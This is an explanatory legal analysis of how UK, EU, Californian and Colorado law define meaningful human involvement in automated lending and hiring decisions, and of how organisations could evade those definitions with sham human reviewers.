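# Defining meaningful human involvement in automated decisions so that the definition resists evasion

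## Why laws ask whether a person took part

An automated decision is a decision about someone that a computer system reaches without any person meaningfully taking part. Banks use such systems to score loan applications, employers use them to sort job candidates, and welfare offices use them to pick out claims that may be fraudulent. Data protection law, which governs how organisations may use information about people, sets special rules for these decisions when their effects are serious enough. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces that law in the United Kingdom. Under its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the rules apply when a decision both lacks meaningful human involvement and has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, such as a refusal of credit.

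Lawyers call a decision "solely automated" if it lacked meaningful human involvement, even if someone was nominally present when the system made it. "Meaningful human involvement" is more than a token gesture, and whether a decision counts as solely automated depends on how much more the law requires.

Laws ask whether a person took part for mostly practical reasons. A person may notice a wrong figure, consider a circumstance the form didn't cover, and answer for the result. The public cares too. In a government survey cited in the ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 91% of UK adults were concerned that computers would increasingly make important decisions about them without human input.

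### Threshold and duty

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes two roles for human involvement in these laws. Human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and the law also requires organisations to carry it out.

Whether a person took a meaningful part in a decision determines which rules apply to it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision in the UK is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". An organisation that makes significant decisions this way must tell people about them, let people make representations, let them contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. If its reviewers take a meaningful part, it owes none of these four safeguards, though LOTI points out that other duties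 of review and transparency will often remain. The distinction matters more in the European Union, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars solely automated significant decisions unless they rest on explicit consent, the needs of a contract, or a specific law. The UK had the same bar until the 2025 Act, and now keeps it only for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

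A law can require an organisation to involve a person. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. These obligations have not yet taken effect because EU lawmakers postponed them in June 2026. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for credit scoring.

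When the law makes human involvement a duty, a lender that appoints an idle overseer has breached that duty but is still bound by it. When human involvement is instead a threshold that determines whether the rules apply, a lender that gets away with appointing an idle reviewer avoids the rules altogether, and its applicants lose the safeguards. In the UK, those safeguards include the right to have a human look at the decision afterwards, so a sham reviewer can deprive an applicant of a genuine review.

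### What a threshold rewards

Suppose, for illustration, that a lender's system handles 1,000 loan applications a day and recommends refusing 200 of them, and that a clerk needs ten minutes to read a file properly. Reading all 200 files would take just over 33 hours, more than four clerks can do in a working day. Approving the recommendations in four batches of 50 would take a few minutes. If the legal test does not distinguish between these arrangements, both put the lender outside the rules on automated decisions, and the 33 hours of reading gain it nothing under those rules.

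A lender gets the full legal benefit once human involvement is just sufficient to pass the test, and gains no further legal benefit from doing more. A lender that looked only at the cost of compliance would compare the cheapest involvement that passes with the cost of the safeguards and choose whichever was lower. If the test were stricter and only real review passed, some lenders would pay for real review and others would automate openly and give applicants their safeguards, and either outcome would be better for applicants than a sham review.

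Lenders have other reasons to read files, since they lose business when they wrongly refuse a good borrower. So the threshold puts pressure on organisations, but it takes evidence to show how far they give in to it.

Some of that evidence comes from hiring. For the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, more than 30 employers described their automated tools to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. Some intended to keep their tools outside the rules on automated decisions. The *Key findings* chapter reports that, for these employers, efficiency conflicted with meaningful involvement in each decision about each candidate, most noticeably when they were rejecting people. In one of the ICO's examples, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Nearly all its decisions are rejections, so reading every rejected application would use up much of the labour that the tool was supposed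 to save.

Companies can face very large fines when a regulator finds that no person took part in a decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated in the case, attributes the fine to a complete absence of human intervention when Uber deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Uber disputes this. Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, says the company will appeal and maintains that its policies include human reviews. Uber may be right, but the case still gives other companies a strong financial reason to be able to point to a person.

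Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, describe a similar incentive in the AI Liability Directive, an EU proposal since withdrawn. The proposal left out systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to describe a system as having a "human in the loop" and do nothing more. They call this "humanwashing", a term modelled on greenwashing that means advertising a human who has no evident effect on the decisions. They also quote the researcher Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that human oversight policies create a loophole that lets government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability for the harm. *Humanwashing* makes an argument about incentives and language, but does not count how many organisations have acted on them.

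### Labels, mistakes and evasion

It would be hard to count the organisations that use automated decision-making, because they choose the labels for their own systems. The ICO wrote in its March 2026 impact assessment that many classify their systems as "AI-enabled analytics" or "decision support" because automated decision-making requires the absence of meaningful human involvement. Official figures are correspondingly low. In 2024, only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data reported automated decision-making, though 10% of large ones did.

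The ICO took the labels as a sign that many systems really do keep some human involvement, and did not mean its remark as an accusation. On its own, the remark does not prove evasion, because a company would say "decision support" whether it had diligent reviewers, had misunderstood its own process or had hired a clerk for show. But "a level of human involvement", the ICO's phrase, may fall well short of meaningful involvement. Self-reports do not settle whether it does. In a survey of organisations using AI that the ICO cites, 84% said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight.

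The ICO's recruitment study gives a reason to distrust the label "decision support" even when employers use it in good faith. Its chapter *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers believed their tools only supported decisions, usually because hiring managers looked at the scores and picked candidates by hand. The evidence pointed to solely automated decisions in practice. In one case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, although a person clicked the button each time.

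The manager's handling of the red candidates was rubber-stamping, which means approving a system's outputs without judging them. The employers in this study volunteered to talk, and the ICO says it was not conducting an audit or an investigation, so the finding cannot tell us how common this is among employers in general. It does show that an organisation can sincerely believe it has human involvement and be wrong.

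Evasion means arranging a system so that it meets a rule's wording but defeats its purpose. The threshold is meant to ensure that a refused applicant gets either a person's judgement or the safeguards that stand in for it, and an evasive arrangement provides neither.

Under the UK Act, a token reviewer fails the wording as well as the purpose, because human involvement must be "meaningful" to count. Evasion is still possible because nobody can directly observe whether involvement is meaningful. Organisations and regulators have to rely on something more concrete, such as a job description, a required click or a log of approvals, and an organisation that wants to evade the law will build its system to satisfy that.

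Three other things can look the same from outside:

- **Honest error.** The lender thinks its clerks are judging applications when they are only passing on scores, as most of the employers in the ICO's study did. Nobody arranged the failure.
- **Decay.** The clerks read every file in January and approve at a glance by June. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, list fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, among the ways that human review fails. Decay can turn into evasion if managers notice it and leave it alone because it is cheap.
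- **Lawful redesign.** The lender gives its clerks the time and authority to decide, precisely in order to escape the rules on automated decisions. The motive is avoidance, but applicants get the human judgement that the rule was meant to secure. The ICO tells employers in terms that they may choose between real involvement and automation with safeguards.

An applicant whose file nobody read is no better off if the lender made an honest mistake than if it skipped the review on purpose. A definition of meaningful involvement therefore has to describe how decisions are made and leave motive to the question of blame.

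### One lender, six arrangements

The lender with 1,000 applications and 200 recommended refusals a day can involve a person in its process in many ways. Six serve here as test cases for definitions. "The clerk" means however many people the work needs.

| Test case | What the clerk does | What the clerk can change |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk sign-off | Must release the refusals, in batches, before they go out | Can hold a batch, but cannot turn a refusal into a loan |
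| Veto window | Nothing, unless the clerk decides to stop a refusal before it goes out | Can stop a refusal; if the clerk does nothing, it goes out |
| Pointless question | Answers a question to which the system already has the answer, such as the income stated on the form | Nothing, so long as the clerk answers truthfully |
| Ignored answer | Judges the application and records "lend" or "refuse" | Nothing, because the system issues its own result regardless |
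| Early filter | Judges 800 applications, after the system has discarded the other 200 unseen | Any of the 800 results and none of the 200 |
| Careful agreement | Studies each of the 200 files | Any of the 200 results, though the clerk almost always agrees with the system |

Bulk sign-off and the veto window are shams in their usual forms, but they can be useful. Chiodo and colleagues regard the power to halt a machine as a crucial safety role, and a clerk who notices that the system has refused everyone in one postcode can prevent harm by stopping the run. The clerk still cannot decide that a particular applicant should have the loan. A veto window is much closer to real review if the clerk has the file, enough time and the power to send the case for a fresh decision.

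The pointless question and the ignored answer are harder to spot from outside, because the clerk is visibly busy. Chiodo and colleagues mention both as obstacles to establishing what a human contributes, and add a worse variant in which the machine inverts the answers it receives. The ignored answer may leave the best paperwork of the six, because every file contains a reasoned human judgement. An inspector who read only the clerk's notes would find nothing wrong.

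The early filter has a different fault. The clerk may do excellent work on the 800 but does none on the 200. Whether the filter fails the test depends on what it does. It seems to fail because the ICO looks for involvement in each decision, about each candidate, at each stage. But the ICO also holds that a yes-or-no screening question, such as whether a job applicant has the right to work in the UK, does not produce a "decision", because the system enforces a fixed rule and evaluates nothing. By that reasoning, a lender's screening out of applicants under 18 would not count as a decision, while its screening out of applicants with low credit scores could.

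Careful agreement tests whether a definition is too strict. A good definition should accept this case and reject the shams, but their override rates can be identical. If the careful clerk changes four refusals out of 200, the override rate, the share of the system's recommendations that the reviewer changes, is 2%. A clerk with a veto window who stops four refusals at random, without opening a file, also intervenes in 2%. If the lender improves its system, the careful clerk will find less to correct and the rate will fall, even though the clerk reads every file as closely as before.

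## What the law requires of a human reviewer

Override rates don't show whether a reviewer is careful, so lawmakers and regulators have based most of their tests on what the reviewer knows, what they have the power to change, and what they do with each file. The oldest of these tests is European and depends on one word.

### The European test

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling". Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone or predict their behaviour, such as whether they will repay a loan. The quoted phrase does not describe a reviewer, so any requirement for one must come from the word "solely". Taken literally, that word would require very little. A lender could argue that its refusals were not based solely on automated processing because an employee clicked "approve"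 on each one.

European data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines they finalised in 2018. As Burns Media summarises the guidelines, a decision that a human merely rubber-stamps still falls under Article 22. The authorities wanted the review to be more than a "token gesture" and to be done by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines do not bind courts, but later tests have kept both conditions.

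A reviewer's authority to change the result may not be enough. Thomas Helbing's legal commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, says a decision falls outside the Article if a person has the power to review the machine's result on its merits and modify it, and actually exercises that power. This could be read to exclude a clerk who reads a file and agrees with the machine's refusal, since the clerk has modified nothing. But Helbing's reasoning supports counting the clerk's review. He argues that the applicant no longer needs a right to human intervention because "the review has already taken place", and a review can take place without changing the result.

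The EU may still amend Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the package would weaken the Article by changing the test of when automation is necessary and how far a contract can justify it. The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appears to have resisted. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early Council text seemed to drop the changes to the Article's structure. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that a later draft restated the right not to be subject to automated processing in a recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede a law's articles.

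The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks can begin only when the European Parliament has adopted one too, as Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) explained in late November. The omnibus has therefore not changed Article 22. The changes that EDRi criticised were about when a company may automate a decision, so they would not have settled what a reviewer must do.

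### The British test

The UK's replacement, Article 22A of the UK GDPR, took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that it applies only from that date, so the old Article still governs earlier decisions. Parliament kept the word "solely" but defined it as the absence of "meaningful human involvement".

UK law leaves most of the phrase "meaningful human involvement" undefined, but it requires anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful to consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The ICO explains that profiling is often complex, which makes it hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge the result. A manager can check a report that someone arrived late six times, but a clerk who receives a credit score built from hundreds of variables has much less to check it against.

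The part of the *Data Protection Act 2018* that covers law enforcement contains the same definition and instruction. It also lets a police force withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but the force must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. A lax reading of "meaningful human involvement" would therefore exempt more decisions from the safeguards and weaken the review that replaces them.

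Ministers have the power to define the phrase further. For now the most detailed account is the regulator's. In a chapter of its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), there are five criteria. The reviewer should:

1. assess and review the decision at an appropriate point, so that the review has an actual impact on the outcome;
2. have the ability to influence the outcome;
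3. have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
4. have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
5. take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

The ICO calls the list non-exhaustive, so a lender could meet all five criteria and still fall short. *New ICO guidance on ADM*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, finds that the draft puts more emphasis than earlier guidance on the reviewer's capacity, the subject of the fourth criterion.

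Reviewers should apply the criteria every time they make a decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unreviewed. Suppose the lender's clerk carefully reads 20 of the day's 200 recommended refusals. At ten minutes a file, that takes three hours and 20 minutes instead of more than 33 hours. It may be a good way to find faults in the system, but the other 180 refusals remain solely automated.

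The reviewer must also act before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while it can still be changed. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system sets credit limits in real time and an employee looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO treats those decisions as solely automated. The law requires an appeals process as one of the safeguards for automated decisions, and a lender cannot use even a good one to show that the original decisions were human. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* recounts that the regulator took a similar position on advertising in November 2026, saying that meaningful oversight takes more than reviewing a campaign's results afterwards.

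The ICO also excludes designing or building a system, because that happens long before any decision about a particular person. Entering data does not count as involvement either, if the system then makes the decision. Both kinds of work affect outcomes, and the designer who sets the lender's cut-off score affects more refusals than any clerk will. But only a reviewer who considers the applicant's file can notice that the score is based on someone else's debt.

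Organisations should keep a record of how the human took part. The chapter does not specify what the record should contain, so a log of clicks and a page of reasons might both seem to qualify.

The five criteria come from guidance that is not yet final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO listed the finished guidance for "Winter 2026". The Information Commission took over the regulator's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), but still uses the initials ICO. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still calls the guidance "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions should follow, but it is not expected to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Courts will have to take the code into account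 in relevant cases, but they have no such duty towards the draft guidance. The five criteria are therefore good evidence of how the regulator will read the Act, but weaker evidence of how a judge will.

### California's three conditions

California put its criteria in the regulation itself. Its rules on automated decision-making technology cover tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making, a narrower range than the state first proposed. Under the text that Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes, a tool substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision "without human involvement". A business that uses such a tool for a significant decision must notify people beforehand, let them opt out and give them access to information about the tool's use. Sourcepoint, a compliance vendor, says these duties apply from 1 January 2027.

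The employment law firm Littler sets out three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision. They must review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information. They must also have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Both sides objected to this wording, and the California Privacy Protection Agency, which wrote the rules, replied in *FSOR Appendix B*. Some commenters feared that companies would escape the rules with "even glancing involvement" by a person, as they said businesses had done with New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools. The agency answered that its definition was a "performance-based standard" and that a business could not certify itself out of coverage. A business that wrongly treats its decisions as human breaks the law.

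Commenters also asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources as well as authority. The agency declined, saying that the duty to analyse the output already includes devoting enough of both to the task. This reading is sensible, since nobody can analyse 50 files in a minute. But it appears in a reply to a comment and not in the rule, so a business could dispute it by saying that the agency refused to write it in.

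Some businesses proposed a lighter test, which would ask only whether the reviewer had the knowledge to analyse outputs "when appropriate" and would not require a review of each result. The agency refused this too. Under that test, a lender could have complied by training one clerk who never opened a file. Some commenters also wanted to replace the word "relevant" with "necessary". The agency kept "relevant" but assured them that the reviewer need not analyse "all" information, so it remains unclear how much a reviewer may skip.

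California's knowledge condition is looser than the British one. Under the ICO's draft, the reviewer should understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. A Californian reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, which might mean no more than knowing that a score below 500 indicates a high chance of default. The agency did not adopt a proposal that the reviewer also consider a thorough description of the system's logic, supplied by its developer. A clerk who knows what a score means but not how the system produced it can still compare it with the rest of the file, but will be slower to spot the kind of applicant for whom the score tends to be wrong.

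Littler tells employers that meaningful human involvement can take a tool outside the rules "entirely", but that this may be impractical when software ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs. British employers told the ICO much the same.

### The AI Act's overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and stop it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

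Nearly all of Article 14 of the AI Act concerns what the overseer is able to do. A lender could buy a well-designed system, train a clerk, give that clerk a working override, and still issue 200 refusals a day that the clerk never opened. The system might comply with Article 14 while every one of those refusals remained solely automated under the GDPR. Once the AI Act's duties take effect, a lender in the EU will therefore have to assess its compliance with each law separately, because evidence of good oversight under the AI Act does not prove human involvement under the GDPR.

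The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

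The second check is useful only if it is done "separately", as the rule requires. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, both will confirm the same false match about once in a hundred. If the second checker sees the first one's approval and follows it, the rate stays at one in ten. Two signatures do not show whether the second checker examined the match or just followed the first approval.

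### Power and conduct

These laws set two types of conditions: conditions on power, which concern what the reviewer can do, and conditions on conduct, which concern what the reviewer does with a case.

| Condition | Where it applies | Type | What an organisation could put on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the decision | UK, California, AI Act | Power | A job description |
| Knowledge or training | UK, California, AI Act | Power | A course certificate |
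| Ability to influence the outcome | UK | Power | A flow chart with a review step before the result goes out |
| Review of the decision or output | UK, California | Conduct | A click marked "reviewed" |
| Attention to relevant data or information | UK, California | Conduct | A ticked list of factors |
| Separate confirmation by two people | AI Act, for remote biometric identification | Conduct | Two signatures |

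An organisation can meet most of the power conditions before the first application arrives, at about the same cost whether the clerk then reads every file or none. Even accurate paperwork can mislead. For example, a clerk may have written authority to overturn any refusal but stop trying because a manager demands an explanation each time.

Conduct takes labour on every file. It accounts for the 33 hours a day that the lender would like to save, so it is the obvious requirement to fake. An organisation can produce paperwork for conduct as well, since a clerk can tick "all factors considered" without considering any, but that paperwork is easier to contradict. If the log holds 200 ticked reviews from a single five-minute period, it is clear that most of them did not happen, even without evidence of what the clerk was thinking.

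Meaningful review requires both the power to change a decision and the work of examining it. A clerk who has the power but does nothing lets the decision take effect when the veto window closes, and a clerk who does all the work without that power can be ignored. The British and Californian tests require both, which gives them an advantage over any rule that requires only "a person with authority to intervene".

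### How courts have judged reviewers

The best-known rulings come from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which decided three cases about drivers for ride-hailing apps on 4 April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023* describes the case most relevant to human reviewers. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts because it concluded that they had committed fraud, and the drivers lost a significant part of their income. In its defense, Uber pointed to its human reviews.

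The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, reports that the decisions were solely automated and that Uber treated the deactivations as final.

The court reached a different result for one driver. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed this driver in person before the deactivation, and BDK Advokati explains that the court thought this made it sufficiently plausible that a human had actually intervened. The other three drivers had no such chance to give their side.

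Neither the British nor the Californian list of conditions includes an interview, and its importance is easy to overstate. An interview is good evidence of conduct, because the employee has to spend time on the case and may learn something the system did not know. It is weaker evidence of power, because an employee can read questions from a script without being able to stop the deactivation. A review also doesn't need an interview, since a clerk with a complete loan file can judge it without phoning the applicant. The ruling is better read as a lesson about evidence, because Uber could point to an event in one driver's case but had only a general claim about its process for the others.

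The two companion cases concerned access to information. According to WageIndicator, Uber drivers wanted data on how the company matched them with passengers and set prices, while drivers for Ola, a rival app, asked about fraud probability scores, earnings profiles and the allocation of journeys. Access matters to the law on human review because a driver who cannot find out how a decision was made will struggle to show that nobody reviewed it. Eurofound notes that in the deactivation case the court also refused to let Uber withhold relevant explanations as trade secrets.

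Other European decisions take the same approach. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) draws an "anti-rubber-stamping principle" from national case law, including the Uber and Ola rulings and decisions on the delivery companies Deliveroo and Foodinho and the Spanish bank Caixabank. On Mike's analysis, a nominal review fails where reviewers approve outputs without authority to deviate from them or without criteria for interpreting them. A right to overrule the machine is therefore not enough. If the lender tells its clerk to "use judgement" on a score of 540 but never explains what 540 means or what might outweigh it, the clerk has no basis for disagreeing and will probably defer to the score.

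More recent credit cases have often been decided on issues other than human review. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that on 28 May 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that a credit agency had inadequately explained its automated decision-making. Datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that Hamburg's data protection authority imposed a substantial fine for poor transparency about automated rejections. It also describes an energy supplier that persuaded Austria's data protection authority that a contract justified its automated decisions. A company that makes this argument doesn't need to claim that a human reviewed its decisions, so its case doesn't change the standard for reviewers.

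The largest recent penalty, the Dutch regulator's fine against Uber, concerned human involvement. The regulator found that nobody took part in the decisions, which is the easiest kind of case to judge, so the finding will offer little guidance on borderline reviews even if it survives Uber's appeal.

### The six arrangements under both tests

The lender's six arrangements are harder to assess. The table shows how the ICO's draft and California's regulation apply to each, assuming the clerk has suitable training and both laws cover the lender.

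| Test case | ICO draft | California |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk sign-off | Fails: the clerk reviews no individual file and cannot alter a refusal | Fails: no analysis and no authority to change the decision |
| Veto window | Fails for every refusal the clerk does not review | Fails for every refusal the clerk does not review |
| Pointless question | Fails: the clerk only enters data | Fails: the clerk does not analyse the output |
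| Ignored answer | Fails: the clerk cannot influence the outcome | Fails if "authority" means working power; may pass if it means permission |
| Early filter | Passes for the 800; fails for the 200 if the filter evaluates applicants | Passes for the 800; fails for the 200 if the filter decides their applications |
| Careful agreement | Passes | Passes |

Bulk sign-off and the pointless question are easy to assess by looking at the work itself. A clerk who releases decisions in batches can delay a refusal but not change it. Typing in an applicant's income lets a clerk change the result only by entering a false figure, which would corrupt the decision. Under the ICO's rule on data entry, the lender cannot count that task as meaningful human involvement.

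Under the veto window, human involvement may be meaningful for some applicants and not for others. Suppose the clerk can send any of the 200 files for a fresh decision but studies only ten. Those ten decisions may well have had meaningful human involvement, but the other 190 did not, even though the clerk had the same power over them. This follows from the ICO's rule that reviewers apply the criteria every time. In California it follows from the duty to analyse the output and from the agency's refusal to accept a reviewer who merely could have looked. A lender could fairly argue that choosing not to intervene in the 190 was a form of judgement if the clerk had read them, but without reading them the clerk had no basis for that choice.

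California's wording leaves a gap when a lender ignores its clerk's answer. Suppose the clerk sees the system's score along with the application, knows how to interpret the score, analyses it with everything else in the file, and has written authority to lend or refuse, but the lender's software discards the clerk's answer. If "authority" means permission, the lender has still met all three conditions. The agency would surely resist that reading, since it describes the standard as performance-based and a clerk whose answer is discarded does not make or change any decision. The ICO's draft leaves less room for argument because its second criterion, the ability to influence the outcome, is separate from its third, the authority to alter it, and this clerk has written authority but no influence. An inspector still has to trace what happens to the answer after the clerk submits it.

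Good review of 800 applications does not make up for the lack of review of the 200 that the early filter discarded. The ICO made this point more generally in an October 2026 call for evidence about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision). According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), organisations must assess the whole workflow, and a person's contribution to a single step may not be enough if machines decide the rest. Businesses asked California's agency to exempt the search software that recruiters use to narrow a pool of applicants. The agency declined, and said that the rules would apply if a business used such software to make a significant decision without human involvement. Both tests leave open whether the filter has made a decision at all.

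A reviewer who carefully considers a case and agrees with the system should count as meaningfully involved, but the ICO's draft could be read to exclude this, because its first criterion refers to a review with "actual impact on the outcome". If the clerk studies 200 files and changes four, a strict reader could say that the review had no impact on the other 196 and that those refusals were solely automated. The ICO's own example suggests otherwise. A clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement even though the manager did what the flag suggested. California's text avoids the problem because its reviewer needs the authority "to make or change" a decision, and a clerk who studies a file and confirms the refusal has made one.

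## How much the machine may influence a decision

The British and Californian rules don't cover a lender whose clerk studies every file, because both tests depend on what the reviewer can do and does. Other laws depend on how much the machine contributed to the decision. They apply if the system's recommendation did enough to shape a refusal, so the clerk's diligence may make no difference.

Lawmakers have described "enough" in at least five ways, listed here from the narrowest to the broadest.

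| Wording | Where it appears | What it catches that the wording above it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | California | (Narrowest: the system decides and no person does) |
| Substantially replace | California | A person is present but has no real part in the decision |
| Substantially assist | New York City's hiring law | A person decides, but leans on the output more than on anything else |
| Materially influence | Colorado; an exemption in the EU's AI Act | The output is one factor among several and still affects the result |
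| Support or assist | Canada's rules for federal departments | The output informs a person, whether or not it changes the result |

This order follows the ordinary meaning of the words, but a definition can change it. "Substantially assist" sounds broad, but New York City defined it so narrowly that a tool can have a very large influence on a decision and still fall outside the definition.

### California's narrowing

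California started with a broad definition. Inside Privacy's *CPPA Releases Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* describes a first draft, from late 2023, that covered any system using personal information and computation to make a decision or "facilitate human decisionmaking". Under that draft, a loan officer who only consulted a credit score would have been using covered technology.

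By March 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) had narrowed the rules so that they would cover only tools that "substantially facilitate" a human decision. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, explained that this meant using the output as a key factor. The agency's example was a score that a human reviewer treats as a primary factor. That wording would have covered a clerk who signs off on recommendations in bulk, and probably also one who considers each recommendation carefully and agrees, unless the careful clerk gave the recommendation little weight.

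The agency formally proposed "substantially facilitate" in November 2024, and businesses objected. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the draft regulations exceeded the agency's authority and encroached on the work of the Legislature and the Governor. In May 2025 the agency changed the phrase to "substantially replace". Charfoos, Reed and Favagehi (2025) noted in *CPPA Proposes Amendments to Draft Regulations on ADMTs* that the new definition resembled those of Colorado and New York City in some ways but focused mainly on the replacement of human decisions.

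The privacy statute did not require the California Privacy Protection Agency to make this change. A commenter argued that the agency could regulate only fully automated systems, but the agency replied that the statute contains no such limit. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), the agency made the change to concentrate on a higher-risk use, simplify compliance "at this time" and move closer to the laws of other jurisdictions. It also said it might revisit the definition.

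Critics disputed that a person's presence lowers the risk. They told the agency that human oversight had not prevented patterns of discrimination, and warned of automation bias. Some proposed a compromise that would also cover systems whose users "heavily rely" on the output. The agency kept its text and pointed to the three conditions that a reviewer must meet.

Each side had a point about incentives. Under "substantially facilitate", a lender that paid for 33 hours of reading a day would probably still have owed its applicants notices and a way to opt out, so it would have gained no legal relief from either real or sham review. Under "substantially replace", a lender gets relief for real review, but also for any sham that the agency fails to detect.

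The agency did guard against a cruder evasion. Its rules exempt everyday tools such as calculators and spreadsheets, but only if they do not replace human decision-making. A lender therefore can't avoid the rules by moving its cut-off score into a spreadsheet that rejects everyone below it.

### Colorado's two-part test

Colorado has kept a test of a system's influence on decisions. Its 2024 AI Act covered systems that made a consequential decision or were "a substantial factor" in one. Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that a new law, signed on 14 May 2026, replaces that Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

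Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, a category that includes lending, hiring, insurance and housing. The definition has two parts, and a system must meet both:

1. The output is a "non-de minimis" factor in the decision, meaning more than a negligible one.
2. The output affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending, or otherwise meaningfully alters how someone makes the decision.

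The law doesn't cover incidental, trivial or clerical uses. It also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. That exclusion is reasonable for a program that puts bank statements in date order, but riskier for one that condenses a 40-page file into a paragraph, because a summary that leaves out two years of punctual repayments can determine the outcome without producing any score. The law also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, which gives a lender some reason to call a doubtful model a fraud check.

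The definition gives no exemption for decisions that a person has reviewed. A Colorado lender that adds a clerk to review its decisions must still tell applicants that it uses the technology and, within 30 days of a refusal, describe the technology's part in the decision. A refused applicant can then request "meaningful human review", which the lender must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

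Colorado's definition of this review requires the reviewer to have training for the task and authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, have enough information to understand the output's limitations and the main factors behind it, and "not default to the system output". This last condition prohibits rubber-stamping outright, but it will be hard to enforce on its own, since a careful reviewer may agree with the system as often as one who rubber-stamps its output. An inspector can more easily check the condition on primary evidence, because whether the reviewer opened the payslips, for example, is a matter of fact.

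A lender could use "commercially reasonable" as an excuse to avoid reviewing refusals by saying that reviews cost too much. The cost depends on how many people ask. If ten of the day's 200 refused applicants request a review, a clerk who needs ten minutes a file will finish in an hour and 40 minutes. The attorney general must adopt rules on these rights by 1 January 2027, which could limit this excuse.

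### The European exemption and the Canadian rule

The EU's AI Act uses material influence to let systems out. A system intended for one of the Act's listed high-risk uses can avoid the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must fit at least one of four descriptions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
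- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating an applicant's documents.

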